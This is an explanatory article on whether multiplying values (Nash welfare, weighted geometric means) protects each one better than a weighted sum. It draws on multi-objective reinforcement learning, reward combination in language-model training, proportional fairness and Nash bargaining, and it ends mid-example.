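# Combining values by a product instead of a sum: does it keep any one value from being sacrificed?

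## What does it mean to combine several values into one score?

Many decisions serve more than one goal. Whoever runs a reservoir wants hydroelectric power, water for the farms downstream and dry land around the lake. A company that trains a language model wants its answers to be both correct and safe. To let a computer make such a decision, designers usually measure each goal with a number and combine the numbers into one score, which the computer tries to make as large as possible. Most often they multiply each number by a weight and add the results. But a program that searches hard for the highest total may find it by giving up one goal entirely to get more of another.

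Multiplying the numbers seems to keep any one value from being sacrificed, since a product is zero if any factor is zero. The idea goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, and machine-learning researchers have applied it to systems with several goals. Whether it works depends on details such as what the program multiplies and when.

### Why several values need a rule

A value here is something worth promoting, with a number for how much of it there is. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Any two policies can be compared on a single value, since either one yields more or they tie. With two values, there may be no overall ranking, because one reservoir policy may generate more power while another causes fewer floods. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*,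 describe the result as a partial ordering. Some policies can be ruled out because another does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The remaining policies form what economists call the Pareto front, which often contains infinitely many policies.

An optimizer (any procedure that searches for the highest score) also can't simply push every value to its maximum. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes that, for language models too, no single policy in general maximizes every reward at once. So the optimizer needs a function that turns the whole list of values into one number. The choice of function matters. Hayes and colleagues complain that engineers who write it are guessing at the preferences of the people who ought to decide, such as the government in the reservoir case.

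### The weighted sum

The weighted sum multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results. For two values A and B with weights w and v, the score is wA + vB. Each weight is the amount that one more unit of its value adds to the score. The weights are positive and by convention sum to one. This is plainly the right rule when, for example, the values are quantities of goods that trade at market prices, because the weights are then the prices and the score is an amount of money.

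Now take one unit of effort, to be split between A and B. Each value grows in step with the effort it receives, so a share x for A gives A = x and B = 1 − x. Let A count slightly more, with a weight of 0.51 against 0.49. The score is

0.51x + 0.49(1 − x) = 0.49 + 0.02x,

which rises all the way to x = 1. The best policy puts everything into A, and B gets nothing, although B counts almost as much. B is sacrificed: driven to zero, or in milder cases to a very small share of the level it could have reached.

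Adjusting the weights does not help much. If B's weight rises to 0.51, all the effort goes to B. At exactly 0.50 each, every split scores the same. No choice of weights makes a 60/40 split the single best answer. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined delivery company whose engineers raise the weights on neglected neighbourhoods and then find that other neighbourhoods are going without. It also gives an example with equal weights, in which an outcome of 10 for one person and 0 for another beats an outcome of 4 for each.

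Randomizing between actions doesn't help either. Under a weighted sum, a mixture of actions scores the average of what those actions score separately, so some single action always does at least as well as the mixture, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains.

A weighted sum can also sacrifice one value when the values are amounts of money. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022), Scott Garrabrant considers someone with 100 dollars who can bet at even odds on a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. The money they would have after heads and the money they would have after tails can be treated as two values, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is highest when they bet all 100 dollars on heads, which leaves them with 200 dollars after heads and nothing after tails. Garrabrant's alternative treats 60 of the dollars as belonging to heads and 40 to tails. Betting each share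 on its own outcome amounts to a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which leaves 120 dollars after heads and 80 after tails.

In these examples, a value is sacrificed partly because the score is a sum and partly because A and B trade off at a constant rate. If effort instead has diminishing returns, so that each value equals the square root of the effort it receives, the same weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give A about 52 percent of the effort and B about 48 percent. A weighted sum sacrifices B only when moving the last bit of effort from B to A still raises the score, as it does here when returns are constant.

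### The product rule

The product rule raises each value to a positive exponent and multiplies the results. For two values the score is A^p × B^q, where the exponents p and q set how much each value counts, as weights do in a sum. The values must not be negative, because two negative numbers can have a positive product, and the rule would then reward an outcome that is bad on both values. When the exponents sum to one, the score is the weighted geometric mean, which Garrabrant compares in *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) with the ordinary weighted average, where each value is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

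When the exponents are equal, the score is called Nash welfare, the n-th root of the product of n values. Taking the root changes the size of the score but not the order of the options, so the plain product is enough to pick a winner among fixed outcomes. In Fan and colleagues' example, values of 10 and 0 have a product of 0, while values of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, or a geometric mean of 4. The product therefore ranks the second option higher, reversing the order given by the sum.

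The two rules also respond differently to how designers measure a value. Any measurement requires a scale, which is the unit, and a zero point, which is the level that counts as 0. Switching A from dollars to cents multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In a weighted sum, the switch makes A count a hundred times as much, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* lists this sensitivity to scale among the faults of weighted sums in language-model training. Moving the zero point can change the product's ranking but not the sum's. For example, adding 10 to the second value in every option raises every sum by the same amount, so the sum's ranking stays the same. But the options (10, 0) and (4, 4) become (10, 10) and (4, 14). Their products change from 0 and 16 to 100 and 56, so the product rule now picks the option it rejected before.

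A product can always be rewritten as a sum. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition and exponents into multipliers:

log(A^p × B^q) = p log A + q log B.

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the option with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. Maximizing a product of values is therefore the same as maximizing a weighted sum of their logarithms, with the exponents as weights.

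Ranking options by the product of their values is the same as ranking them by the sum of the values' logarithms, which builds in diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, because each is a doubling. With a milder curve such as the square root, losing B entirely lowers the score by a finite amount, because the square root of zero is zero, and a big enough gain in A can offset the loss. The logarithm falls without limit as B approaches zero, so no finite gain elsewhere can offset losing B entirely.

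Multiplying values instead of adding them is therefore claimed to keep any one of them from being sacrificed. Suppose no value can be negative, and at least one available option gives every value more than zero. That option has a positive product, while any option that leaves some value at zero has a product of zero, however large the other values are. So an optimizer that maximizes the product will never leave a value at zero, and in the effort example it divides the effort between A and B. An argument in the discussion of *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* applies the same property to uncertain outcomes. On this argument, a designer who wants a robot to avoid some state of the world no matter what can give that state a utility of zero and average geometrically, whereas no finite utility would guarantee this under ordinary averaging.

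The logic is sound, but it only rules out letting any value fall to zero. It doesn't guarantee a decent amount of each value, and it depends on zero being set in the right place.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Policies rarely produce the same outcome every time, so scoring a policy requires averaging over outcomes. With a product, it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication. The product of averages takes the average of each value over all outcomes and then multiplies those averages. The average of products multiplies the values within each outcome and then averages the results.

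Fan and colleagues give an example in which the product of averages and the average of products differ greatly. In half of its runs, a policy yields 1 of the first value and 0 of the second, and in the other half it yields the reverse. Each value averages 0.5, so the policy looks well balanced when judged by the product of averages, which is 0.25. But one of the values is zero in every run, so the average of products is 0, the worst possible score.

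Taking a root of the product made no difference to the ranking of fixed outcomes, but it does when we score each outcome first and then average the scores. We can compare the alternating policy with a steady one that always yields 0.4 of each value and a gamble that yields 1 of both with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing.

| Policy | Product of averages | Average of plain products | Average of geometric means |
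|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: (1, 0) or (0, 1), half the time each | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |
| Steady: (0.4, 0.4) every time | 0.16 | 0.16 | **0.40** |
| Gamble: (1, 1) with probability 0.3, otherwise (0, 0) | 0.09 | **0.30** | 0.30 |

A different policy scores highest in each column. Doubling both values quadruples the plain product, so averaging it favours gambles in which both values can be high together, even if both are usually low. The geometric mean only doubles, which removes this advantage. With an equally weighted sum, the three policies score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 whether the averaging comes first or last, so their ranking doesn't change.

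Whether to average first or combine the values first depends on whether the person or organisation affected experiences many outcomes or just one. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use and average speed, so averaging first makes sense. The patient gets one outcome, and a good average across other patients doesn't make it any better. Averaging first is called "scalarised expected returns", and combining first is called "expected scalarised returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) drew the same distinction, with an example of a policy that scores better when averaging comes first but scores zero in every individual episode.

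Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, which is to combine the values at every time step and add up the results. In their example, a car does far more damage in one hard impact than in many light ones, so the harm has to be calculated at each moment, not from the total force over a journey. A product is strictest when applied at every step, since an agent that served only A in the morning and only B in the afternoon would score zero all day. More broadly, they argue that a single problem can involve several timescales, as when a toxic substance harms workers both through one large dose and through years of small ones.

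### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the total reward along it, often with later rewards counting for less, is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. When there are several values, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single reward. Each entry is a reward signal, meaning a value that someone measures during training.

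For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Each action adds a piece of text, and a trajectory is a complete response to a prompt. Some rewards come from simple checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Others come from a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score responses. In the usual method, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred response tends to score higher. Developers then use the reward model to score responses one at a time.

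That change of use matters for products because a product depends on where zero lies. In the standard method, the predicted chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Some developers anchor the scores by adding a penalty on the squared sum of the two, but this pulls each pair toward opposite sides of zero, and a product can't handle negative scores.

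The training algorithm uses the scores to change the policy. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually relies on a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves memory by not using a critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a turning point for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the responses with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. If all the responses in a group have the same score, every difference is zero and their rewards don't change the policy. A product makes such ties more likely,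 because it gives zero to every response that scores zero on any one value.

The standard way to combine several reward signals is to take their weighted sum and then normalize it, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026). *SAW* (2026) reports that developers normally fix the weights in advance. Normalizing removes the scale and zero point of the combined score, so scores of 30, 30, 10 and 10 become the same four numbers as 3, 3, 1 and 1. Because it happens after the rewards are combined, it can't correct the scale of one reward inside a sum or the zero point of one reward inside a product.

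## How much protection does a product give, and when does it fail?

A weighted sum with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 puts the whole unit of effort into A. With the same two numbers as exponents, the product rule gives A 51 percent of the effort and B 49 percent. The easiest way to see this is to take the logarithm of the score, which is

0.51 log x + 0.49 log(1 − x),

where x is A's share. The slope of log x is 1/x, so moving a little more effort to A raises the first term at a rate of 0.51/x and lowers the second at a rate of 0.49/(1 − x). At the best split the two rates are equal, which happens at x = 0.51. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would make a 60/40 split the single best answer.

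### Weights that change with the level

Under the product rule, increasing A raises the logarithm of the score at a rate equal to A's exponent divided by A's current level. This ratio is the effective weight on A, and unlike a weight in a sum, it rises as A shrinks.

| Share of effort for A | Effective weight on A | Effective weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 49 |
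| 0.999 | 0.51 | 490 |

Once A has 99 percent of the effort, the next bit of effort is worth about 95 times as much on B as on A. B's effective weight grows without limit as B approaches zero, so an optimizer that can move effort in small steps always does better by stopping before B reaches zero.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to design molecules with several required properties, gives the matching formula for the geometric mean. With N rewards, the slope with respect to any one of them is the geometric mean divided by the product of N and that reward. All these slopes share the geometric mean as a factor, so the relative weights are the same as for the logarithm. The absolute size of the slopes can still matter to an optimizer that follows them. For a plain product of A and B, the slope with respect to A is B and the slope with respect to B is A, so if both values start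 at zero, both slopes are zero and the optimizer has nothing to follow.

At the best split in the effort example, both effective weights equal 1, so near that point the product acts like a sum with equal weights. In general, each value's effective weight is its exponent divided by its chosen level. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, point out that maximizing a sum with these weights fixed is a different problem from maximizing the product, and can have several best solutions with very different balances. In the effort example, a sum with equal weights gives every split the same score, including the one that leaves B with nothing. The product protects B because B's weight rises as its level falls. Kim and colleagues show that the two problems have the same solution once training includes a penalty for straying from the data, because the penalty breaks the ties.

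They also compared the two rules in a small grid world with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The policy that maximized the sum favoured the nearest goal, while the one that maximized Nash welfare balanced its visits among the three. With the Nash policy, total return was only slightly lower, at 0.082 instead of 0.086, and Jain's index, a measure of evenness that equals 1 when all the returns are the same, was 0.996 instead of 0.50. This is a toy problem, but it shows that a policy can balance objectives with little loss in total return.

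An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate its effective weights from samples, and the estimates tend to be too high. Suppose a value's true average is 0.1, but the agent estimates it as 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. These estimates are right on average, but dividing 1 by them gives weights of 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3 instead of the correct 10. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of bias for a broad class of curved scoring rules and give a method that controls it. For rules like the product, they need every return to stay above some fixed positive number, because otherwise the weights have no upper bound.

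### The proportional guarantee

Rising weights explain why no value ends at exactly zero, but a value could still end very close to it. Under certain conditions, a theorem guarantees each value a much higher minimum, equal to its exponent's share of the most that value could reach.

The theorem's main condition is that the attainable set, meaning all the combinations of levels that some policy can produce, is convex. This means that every weighted average of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. The theorem also requires that no value is negative, each value is positive in at least one attainable outcome, and a best outcome exists. The levels are u₁, …, uₙ, and the exponents are w₁, …, wₙ, which sum to one.

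Let u* be the attainable outcome with the highest product. All its levels are positive, because an equal mixture of each value's best outcome already has a positive product. Now take any other attainable outcome u and move a small fraction t of the way from u* towards it. Convexity makes the new outcome attainable. Value i changes by t(uᵢ − uᵢ*), so its logarithm changes by about t(uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ*, and the logarithm of the whole score changes by about

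t × [w₁(u₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + wₙ(uₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ*].

If the bracket were positive, a small enough step would raise the score, and u* would not be the best outcome. So the bracket is at most zero. Since the exponents sum to one, this is the same as

w₁u₁/u₁* + … + wₙuₙ/uₙ* ≤ 1.

This holds for every attainable u, including the outcome in which value i reaches its maximum, Mᵢ. None of the terms is negative, so the term for value i can't exceed 1 by itself. That gives wᵢMᵢ/uᵢ* ≤ 1, or

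uᵢ* ≥ wᵢMᵢ.

Economists and engineers call this inequality proportional fairness. It means that if we switched to any other outcome, the average percentage change in the values, weighted by their exponents, would be zero or negative. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) proves the version with equal exponents for collective decisions of any kind, and traces it to Frank Kelly's work on sharing capacity in communication networks. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) states the version with unequal exponents.

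In the effort example, the product rule gives A and B exactly their guaranteed floors, 0.51 and 0.49. When the tradeoff between the values is less sharp, both end up above their floors. If each value is the square root of the effort it receives, the same split gives A 0.71 of its maximum and B 0.70.

The minimum that a product guarantees each value falls as the number of values rises. Two equally weighted values are each guaranteed at least half of their maximum, but twenty are guaranteed only 5 percent each, which may count as a sacrifice. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2018) remarks that this floor can become arbitrarily poor when there are many users. Still, no other rule can guarantee more to every value in every problem. If twenty values compete for one unit of effort at constant returns, the percentages of their maximums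 that they reach add up to 100, so they can't all get more than 5 percent.

Often, though, a value competes with only a few of the others. Allybokus and colleagues prove a higher guaranteed minimum for connections in a shared network, where two connections compete only if they share a link. With equal weights, a connection that competes with three others gets at least a quarter of what it could have alone, even if the network carries a thousand connections.

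The inequality also protects groups of values that can rise together. Suppose five of ten equally weighted values would all benefit from the same alternative outcome. Individually, each is guaranteed only a tenth of its maximum. But Ebadian and colleagues show that a proportionally fair outcome also satisfies a condition on groups. Here, that condition guarantees that at least one of the five already has half or more of what the alternative would give it, so an optimizer can't hold all five near a tenth of what they could have together.

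### When the options can't be mixed

The proof assumes that we can move a small part of the way from one outcome to another. Suppose instead that there are only two options, (1, 1) and (0.01, 1000), and that the two values have equal exponents. The products are 1 and 10, so the product rule picks the second option. This leaves the first value at 1 percent of its maximum, whereas the guarantee would have kept it at 50 percent or more.

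More extreme options can make the loss as large as we like. For example, (0.0001, 1000000) has a product of 100 but leaves the first value at 0.01 percent of its maximum. So without convexity, the product rule guarantees no fixed positive share of that maximum. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) notes that the outcome with the highest product need not be proportionally fair, since a proportionally fair outcome may not exist. None exists when the options are (0.01, 1000) and (1, 1), because switching from either one to the other brings a large average percentage gain. Switching to (1, 1) raises the first value by 9,900 percent and lowers the second by 99.9 percent, while switching back lowers the first by 99 percent and raises the second by 99,900 percent.

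Now let the agent choose between the two options at random, with probability p of the first. The average levels are

0.01 + 0.99p and 1000 − 999p,

and their product is highest when p is about 0.495. The first value then averages about 0.50 and the second about 505, so each has just over half of its maximum. The product of these averages is about 253, far above the 10 that the second option scores alone.

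The mixture protects only the averages, since the first value is still 0.01 in slightly more than half of all cases. Mixing also doesn't help if the score is the average of products. Any mixture of the two options then scores between 1 and 10, so the second option alone still scores highest. The proportional guarantee for random mixtures therefore holds for the product of averages but not for the average of products.

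Ebadian and colleagues need only a weaker version of the convexity condition, in which some attainable outcome is at least as good on every value as the weighted average would be. Dividing a resource with constant or diminishing returns satisfies this version without randomizing. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) gives a typical case, in which N people share divisible items and each gets at least 1/N of the value they would get from having all the items.

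The condition fails when returns increase with effort. Suppose each value is the square of the effort it receives, as when a half-finished project is worth much less than half a finished one. The best fixed split is still 51 to 49, but A reaches only 0.26 and B 0.24, about half of their floors. Putting all the effort into A with probability 0.51, and otherwise all of it into B, would bring the averages back to 0.51 and 0.49.

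For a learning agent, whether the condition holds depends on which policies are available. Kim and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible frequencies form a convex set, and each value's average return is a weighted sum of them, so the returns available across all policies also form a convex set. But a neural network of a given size may represent only some of those policies. *FedHV* (2026), which presents a method for training a network on several objectives, states that the set of results a network can reach is generally not convex. It therefore claims only a local version of proportional fairness, which rules out average percentage gains from small changes to the network's parameters but not from large ones. Training could stop with one value far below its share, even though very different parameters would do much better.

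Even without mixtures, a product gives some protection if the values have an upper limit. Suppose n equally weighted values all lie between 0 and 1, and some option gives every one of them at least 0.5. The option with the highest product must then have a product of at least 0.5ⁿ. Since no factor can exceed 1, each value in that option must also be at least 0.5ⁿ. This guaranteed minimum is 0.25 with two values, but less than 0.001 with ten.

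### Percentage for percentage

With equal exponents, a product offsets a loss in one value if the other rises by the same factor. A 1 percent loss requires a gain of about 1 percent, halving one value requires doubling the other, and cutting one to a hundredth requires a hundredfold gain. The product rule selects (0.01, 1000) because that option gives a thousandfold gain for a hundredfold loss.

In a product, a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another, unless the loss takes that value to exactly zero. The main threat to a value is therefore another value that can grow by an enormous factor, especially if the two can't be mixed. Unequal exponents change how large the gain must be. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the second value must grow 512-fold to make up for halving the first, while the first must grow only about 8 percent to make up for halving the second. A low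 exponent weakens a value's protection against large losses and also lowers its guaranteed share. All these proportions depend on where the designer sets the zero point.

### From the sum to the minimum

The sum and the product both belong to a family of rules called alpha-fairness, which engineers use to share network capacity. A single number α, zero or higher, selects the rule. For α other than 1, the score is

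w₁u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + wₙuₙ^(1−α)/(1−α),

and for α = 1 it is the weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes as the product does. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary weighted sum. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) derives the other connections. As α approaches 1, (x^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α) approaches log x, and subtracting the constant doesn't affect the ranking. As α grows without limit, the lowest value comes to dominate the score, and the rule becomes the minimum, which judges an outcome by its worst-off value alone.

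*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses essentially the same family to combine reward models, with p in place of 1 − α. The sum corresponds to p = 1, the product to p = 0, and the minimum to p = −∞.

The effective weight on a value is now its original weight divided by the α-th power of its level. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, express this as a rate of exchange. With equal weights, if one value is ten times as high as another, a gain of one unit for the lower value makes up for a loss of 10^α units for the higher one. This loss is 1 unit under the sum, about 3 when α is 0.5, 10 under the product and 100 when α is 2.

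A large enough gain in one value can make up for a zero in another only if α is below 1, as it is with the square root. With equal weights, (0, L) beats (1, 1) if L is greater than 2^(1/(1−α)). L must exceed 4 when α is 0.5, 1,024 when α is 0.9, and about 10³⁰ when α is 0.99. When α is 1 or more, no finite L is enough, because a value's contribution falls without limit as the value approaches zero. The minimum also ranks any outcome containing a zero last, because that outcome scores 0.

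When α is below 1, the first unit of a value is extremely valuable but not indispensable. If the attainable set is convex, this is enough to keep every value above zero for any positive α, because the first small step away from zero always gains more than it loses elsewhere. The rules then differ in how far above zero the values end up, which depends heavily on the units used.

In the effort example with equal weights, measuring B in a unit a thousand times smaller raises its maximum to 1,000, while A's stays at 1. The table shows how much of its own maximum each value gets.

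| α | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | Product | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Lowest sum of reciprocals | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| ∞ | Minimum | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Only the product (α = 1) is unaffected by the change of unit. When α is below 1, the value with the larger numbers gets nearly everything. When α is above 1, that value counts as already well off, so nearly everything goes to the other. The lower bounds that Allybokus and colleagues derive for α up to 1 show the source of this dependence on units. Each bound includes the competitors' maximums raised to the power 1 − α, so they drop out only when α is 1.

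If the units are comparable, the last row of the table is not a failure, since A and B both end up at 0.999. A designer may then prefer an α above 1 to help whichever value is lowest. *C-MORAL* considers a smooth version of the minimum for this purpose. At a high enough setting, it directs nearly all improvement to the weakest property.

Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, so it isn't obvious which value suits a given application. A small difference in α can change which option is chosen. If the options are (1, 1) and (0.01, 1000), and mixtures of the two aren't allowed, the product (α = 1) ranks the second option higher, but any α above about 1.07 ranks the first higher.

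## Why choose a product on principle, and does it settle how much each value counts?

Within the alpha-fairness family, only the product gives the same answer in every system of units. That property is also central to the oldest argument for the product, which is about two people trying to agree on a deal. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out a few conditions that a fair deal should meet and proved that only the deal with the highest product of the two people's gains meets them all.

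### Nash's conditions

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns the first five items in the table and Jack owns the other four.

| | Book | Whip | Ball | Bat | Box | Pen | Toy | Knife | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Bill | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Worth to Jack | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are utilities, which represent a person's preferences among gambles as well as things. The pen is worth 1 to Jack and the knife 2, so he would be equally happy with the pen or a 50% chance of the knife. Such preferences determine a person's utilities except for the zero point and the scale. Nash sets the zero point at no deal, so each person's number is their gain from trading. The scale is still arbitrary for each person, so Bill's units can't be compared with Jack's.

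The highest product comes from a deal in which Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill receives 20 and gives up 8, for a gain of 12, while Jack receives 9 and gives up 4, for a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60.

Four conditions lead to this deal. Efficiency rules out any deal if another would give both people more. Without it, making no deal would satisfy the other three. Symmetry requires equal gains whenever the available gains look the same from both sides, which Nash takes to express equal bargaining skill. Without symmetry, the two gains could have unequal exponents in the product. Scale invariance requires the deal to stay the same when either person's gains are measured in a different unit. Without it, the other conditions would also allow Bill and Jack to maximize the sum of their gains or the smaller gain.

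Under the remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, two people who would choose a certain deal should still choose it if some of the other deals become unavailable. Nash argued that people who consider a deal fair should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others. This condition is probably the easiest to doubt, since the deals that disappear may have been one person's best prospects. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that does without it and gives both people the same fraction of the most each could hope to gain. For Bill and Jack, that fraction is about 62 percent.

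Bill and Jack's case shows why the four conditions together leave only the product. Scale invariance lets us divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, so the deal becomes (1, 1). By the inequality behind the proportional guarantee, no available deal, including random mixtures of deals, now has gains totaling more than 2. We can then add imaginary deals, none with a total above 2, until the set is the same when Bill and Jack swap places. In this larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets us remove the imaginary deals without changing the answer, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the real problem.

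Scale invariance makes a large difference here. In the original units, the highest possible sum is 18, for example when Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change which deal has the highest product. But each item is now worth at least 1,000 to Jack and at most 10 to Bill, so the sum is highest when Jack takes all nine items, leaving Bill with nothing. If Bill's numbers were multiplied instead, the sum would be highest when Bill takes everything.

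Nash's theorem picks a single deal for two people. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended it to rank all the options open to a society of any size. They measured each person's gain over a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and proved that under certain conditions society must rank options by the product of these gains. One condition is that everyone counts equally. Another is that the ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences among those two and the worst state. Nash measured gains from a different starting point, which can change which option is chosen.

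### Making the sum and the minimum agree

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) reaches Nash's solution differently, starting from the two rules that compete with it. In both, a hypothetical person chooses for a group from behind a veil of ignorance, meaning they don't know which member they will turn out to be. The utilitarian rule maximizes the chooser's expected utility, which is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, while the egalitarian rule maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off.

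One person can dominate the result whether we maximize the sum of utilities or the minimum. In Garrabrant's example for the sum, Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion" units of utility from every cookie, so the sum is highest when he receives nearly all the resources. In the example for the minimum, Oscar the Grouch hates everything and gets at most a bazillionth of a unit even in the best of worlds. Oscar is always the worst off, so maximizing the minimum means devoting nearly everything to him. Changing the zero point or scale of a person's utility can create such a monster, and the person's preferences don't determine which zero point or scale is right.

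Garrabrant identifies three things that a rule might need to know about each person. The table adds the product for comparison.

| Rule | Probability of being each person | Zero points | Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Minimum | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Product | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Garrabrant considers the scales the hardest of the three to find. The probabilities seem closer to an empirical question, and the zero points might come from some default world that leaves room for everyone to have at least zero. Garrabrant has no direct answer for the scales, and instead asks whether any choice of them would make the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree.

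There are always scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian accept the same option, provided random mixtures are available and some option gives everyone more than zero. The proof uses the same rescaling as Nash's. It takes the option with the highest product, using the probabilities as exponents, and chooses scales on which everyone gets exactly 1 from it. The inequality behind the proportional guarantee then rules out any higher average utility, so the utilitarian accepts this option. The egalitarian accepts it too, because an option that gave everyone more than 1 would have a higher average.

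For Bill and Jack, the scales that work divide Bill's gain by 12 and Jack's by 5. When the rescaled gains are added, the deal with the highest product scores 1 + 1 = 2. The deal with gains of 14 and 4 scores about 1.97, and the deal in which Jack keeps the knife, with gains of 6 and 7, scores 1.9.

The two rules can also agree on something other than the Nash solution, as Garrabrant shows with a three-person case in the discussion below the post. The first person's utility is at most 1, and the squares of the other two people's utilities add up to at most 1. If the first person's scale is small enough, they are always the worst off, so the egalitarian accepts any split between the other two that leaves both well above the first. On suitable scales, the utilitarian accepts it too. This can't happen if we also require everyone to end up with equal utility on the chosen scales. Suppose the agreed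 option gives everyone 1 and no option has an average above 1. The average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so no option has a weighted geometric mean above 1 either, and the agreed option must be the Nash solution.

The idea is older than Garrabrant's post. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, required an acceptable outcome to be both efficient and equitable on some set of scales. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Shapley with showing that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that meets this requirement. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, proves a version for unequal exponents, where each person's weight in the sum is the egalitarian's scale for them multiplied by their exponent.

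Still, this doesn't tell us how to compare people. We got the factors of 12 and 5 from the deal with the highest product, and a different barter between the same two people would give different factors. The scales would be more convincing if utilitarians and egalitarians could reach them by adjusting to each other. Matveenko studies a procedure of this kind, which starts from some outcome, finds the weights that make it efficient, uses those weights to find the equitable outcome, and repeats. Whether it converges depends on the shape of the available set. If the set is a quarter circle and the first person starts with twice as much as the second, the next round gives the second twice as much as the first. The procedure keeps alternating between these two outcomes and never reaches the Nash solution, where both people have equal amounts.

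The product is also not always a compromise between the sum and the minimum. It is for Bill, who gains at least 14 under the sum, 12 under the product and 6.75 under the minimum with random mixtures. Rachmilevitch proves that when two people with diminishing returns share a divisible good, the product's choice always lies between the other two, but shows that this can fail with three people. Suppose that three people share one unit of a good, and that the whole unit would give them utilities of 6, 3 and 0.5 respectively. With constant returns, the sum gives everything to the first person, the minimum gives each person a utility of 0.4, and the product gives them 2, 1 and 0.17. The second person therefore does better under the product than under either of the other rules, while the third does much worse than under the minimum.

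### From people to the values of one agent

The mathematics doesn't require the parties to be separate people. Garrabrant's series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) covers techniques that maximize the geometric mean of features "of the world or the self". In one example, a person is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5 by how much an hour of work achieves there. With exponents of 2/3 and 1/3, the best plan is to work full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play full time in worlds 1 and 2. The enormous importance of saving the world doesn't change the plan, because it multiplies every plan's score by the same factor.

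An earlier forum comment had suggested a product as a way to represent the complexity of human values. Suppose that someone values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge, and scores them as

100 × pleasure + 50 × kittens + 25 × mathematics.

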